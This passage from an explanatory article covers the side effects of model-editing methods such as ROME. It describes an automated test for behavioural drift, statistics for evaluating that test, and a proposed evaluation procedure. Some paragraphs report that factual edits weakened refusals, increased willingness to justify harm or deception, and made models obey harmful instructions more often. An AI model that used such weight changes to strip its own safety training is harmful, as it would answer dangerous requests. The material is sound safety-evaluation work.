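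1. Group prompts by topic and have both models answer the same prompts at length.
2. Set aside some of the prompts in each group for testing.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the remaining prompts and ask it to describe how the two models differ. This description is the hypothesis.
4. Give another language model the hypothesis and one answer to a test prompt, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
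5. Test whether the scores separate the two models' answers better than chance.

The last step uses a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores. The researchers also report the AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC in the hallucination studies. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

Their largest set of prompts produces 135 hypotheses. If the edit had changed nothing, about seven of these would still pass a test at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the *k*-th one its own limit:

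limit for the *k*-th p-value = 0.05 × k / 135

The limit is 0.00037 for the smallest p-value and 0.0037 for the tenth smallest. The procedure finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts the corresponding hypothesis, along with all those with smaller p-values. This is meant to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses at or below 5 per cent.

As a check, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn. In every run, the method produced at least one accepted hypothesis that described the persona, even though the prompts were about other traits.

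They then used ROME to make ten factual edits, one after another, to Llama 3 8B. These are the averages over three runs:

| Prompts | Hypotheses | Accepted | AUC of accepted hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (values and character traits) | 135 | 41 | 0.63 |
| BOLD (openings of texts about people and groups) | 50 | 37 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 15 | 13 | 0.71 |

A standard test on the Persona statements, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change. But in longer answers, the edited model often turned to politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania or the USSR, and it tended to describe entertainers as political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the content of the edits had apparently spread to unrelated prompts. The edited model also expressed more support for dominance and was more willing to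 justify harm or deception.

The evidence for the topic drift is stronger than the evidence for the altered moral judgements. A hypothesis often combines several differences, and it can pass the test even if only one of them is real. The method's final summary, which groups the accepted hypotheses into themes, is not statistically tested. The researchers also did not compare the ROME edits with random changes of the same size, so some of the drift could come from general damage to the model. ROME changes a whole output matrix, and a smaller edit to a few neurons might have fewer side effects.

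The choice of prompts also affects which side effects are found. Pope and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from the Persona prompts passed, but about 10 of the 50 from BOLD did, and these described the model's answers as vaguer and less accurate. Each hypothesis costs about nine US cents, so trying several sets of prompts is cheap.

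### Refusals and collapse after factual edits

Factual edits can also weaken a model's refusals, even if the new fact has nothing to do with safety. Banerjee (2025) studied this in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* by editing different layers of Llama 2 7B and measuring how often it gave harmful answers in the form of pseudocode. Researchers have also found that small changes to a model's weights in general can compromise its safety training. Refusals may depend on relatively few neurons, or on the same later layers that an edit disturbs.

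In some cases, a single ROME edit has made a model collapse, with much higher perplexity and a loss of unrelated abilities. Later work traced many of these failures to an inconsistency in common versions of the software. ROME divides the change to the weights by a number that depends on the neurons' activations on the subject of the fact. The software measured these activations with other text in front of the subject in one part of the formula and without it in another. If this mismatch shrinks the divisor from 1 to 0.01, the change becomes a hundred times as large. The problem mainly affected subjects at the start of a text, where activations are often unusual. Measuring the activations consistently prevents most of these sudden failures, but damage can still build up over many edits.

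### A testing procedure

No single test covers all these problems. A thorough evaluation compares the original and edited models in several ways, at the strength that engineers intend to use:

| Test | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Compare next-token probabilities on articles, books and code | General damage |
| Near-miss prompts | Use prompts that resemble the target but should keep their old answers | An edit that reaches too far |
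| Other skills | Count the answers gained and lost on each task | Neurons with several uses |
| Open-ended writing | Compare long answers without knowing which model wrote them | Drift in topic, tone or judgement |
| Safety behaviour | Make harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Too few or too many refusals |
| Random edits | Make changes of the same size to the same number of neurons in the same layers | Damage that almost any edit would cause |
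| Repeated edits | Apply many edits in several different orders and keep testing | Damage that builds up |

**Unrelated text.** Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the whole vocabulary into account. If *p* is a token's probability in the original model and *q* its probability in the edited one, then

KL divergence = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all tokens

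Suppose the original model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If an edit swaps the probabilities of those two tokens, perplexity stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

Averages of either measure can hide a severe local loss. Suppose that a test text has 10,000 tokens and the original model has a perplexity of 10. Ten of the tokens complete a name that the model knows well, and it gives each of them a probability of 0.9. An edit lowers this to 0.0001 and changes nothing else. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, and the loss on a token is −ln(probability), so:

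- The loss on each of the ten tokens rises by ln(0.9 / 0.0001), or 9.1.
- The average loss rises by 10 × 9.1 / 10,000, or 0.0091.
- The new perplexity is 10 × e^0.0091, or 10.09.

The model can no longer complete the name, but its perplexity has risen by less than 1 per cent. If the edit also made the other tokens 1 per cent more probable, perplexity would fall slightly. It is therefore important to look at the tokens and topics with the largest changes as well as the average.

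Perplexity and benchmark accuracy can also change by very different amounts in real models. When Ji and colleagues zeroed the keystone neurons in Qwen3 8B, perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, but accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks, including one where it had been 94 per cent. Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite pattern in OLMo-7B, where removing two super weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024 but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. The science test compared the probabilities of a few fixed answers, and a model can still rank those after it has lost the ability to write.

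If an edit changes the capital of France, useful near-miss prompts include ones about the capital of Italy, the largest city in France and the location of the Eiffel Tower. For a grammar edit, they could include sentences with the same words but a different subject. The number of prompts limits how low a rate of loss the test can rule out. If 300 randomly chosen prompts show no losses, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

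A net score doesn't show how many correct answers an edit spoiled. An edit that corrects 30 answers and spoils 28 barely changes accuracy, although the model now answers 58 questions differently. The offsets in AdaRAS, for instance, spoiled some correct answers. Tasks that share neurons with the target skill deserve the most attention, and attribution scores can help identify them.

**Open-ended writing and safety.** Pope and colleagues' method suits long answers, and also running it on a randomly edited model would help separate general damage from the effects of the chosen edit. Safety tests are necessary even for edits whose purpose is unrelated to safety. For example, scaling up hallucination neurons made models more likely to obey harmful instructions.

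Measuring the damage from random edits takes more than one random set of neurons, because a few sets may cause most of it. In Llama 3.2 1B, Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random outputs of one of the MLP's input matrices, and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Since perplexity rarely falls much below its original value, most sets must have done less damage than average, and a few far more. Testing only one set could easily have made such edits seem harmless.

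**Repeated edits.** Tests run after the first few edits are a poor guide to the effects of later ones. When 100 edits were made with Output Vector Editing, most of the damage came during the last 50, and the amount of damage varied greatly with the order of the edits. Engineers who plan to make 1,000 edits should therefore test the model at intervals and after the final edit, saving the weights each time so they can return to the last version that passed.
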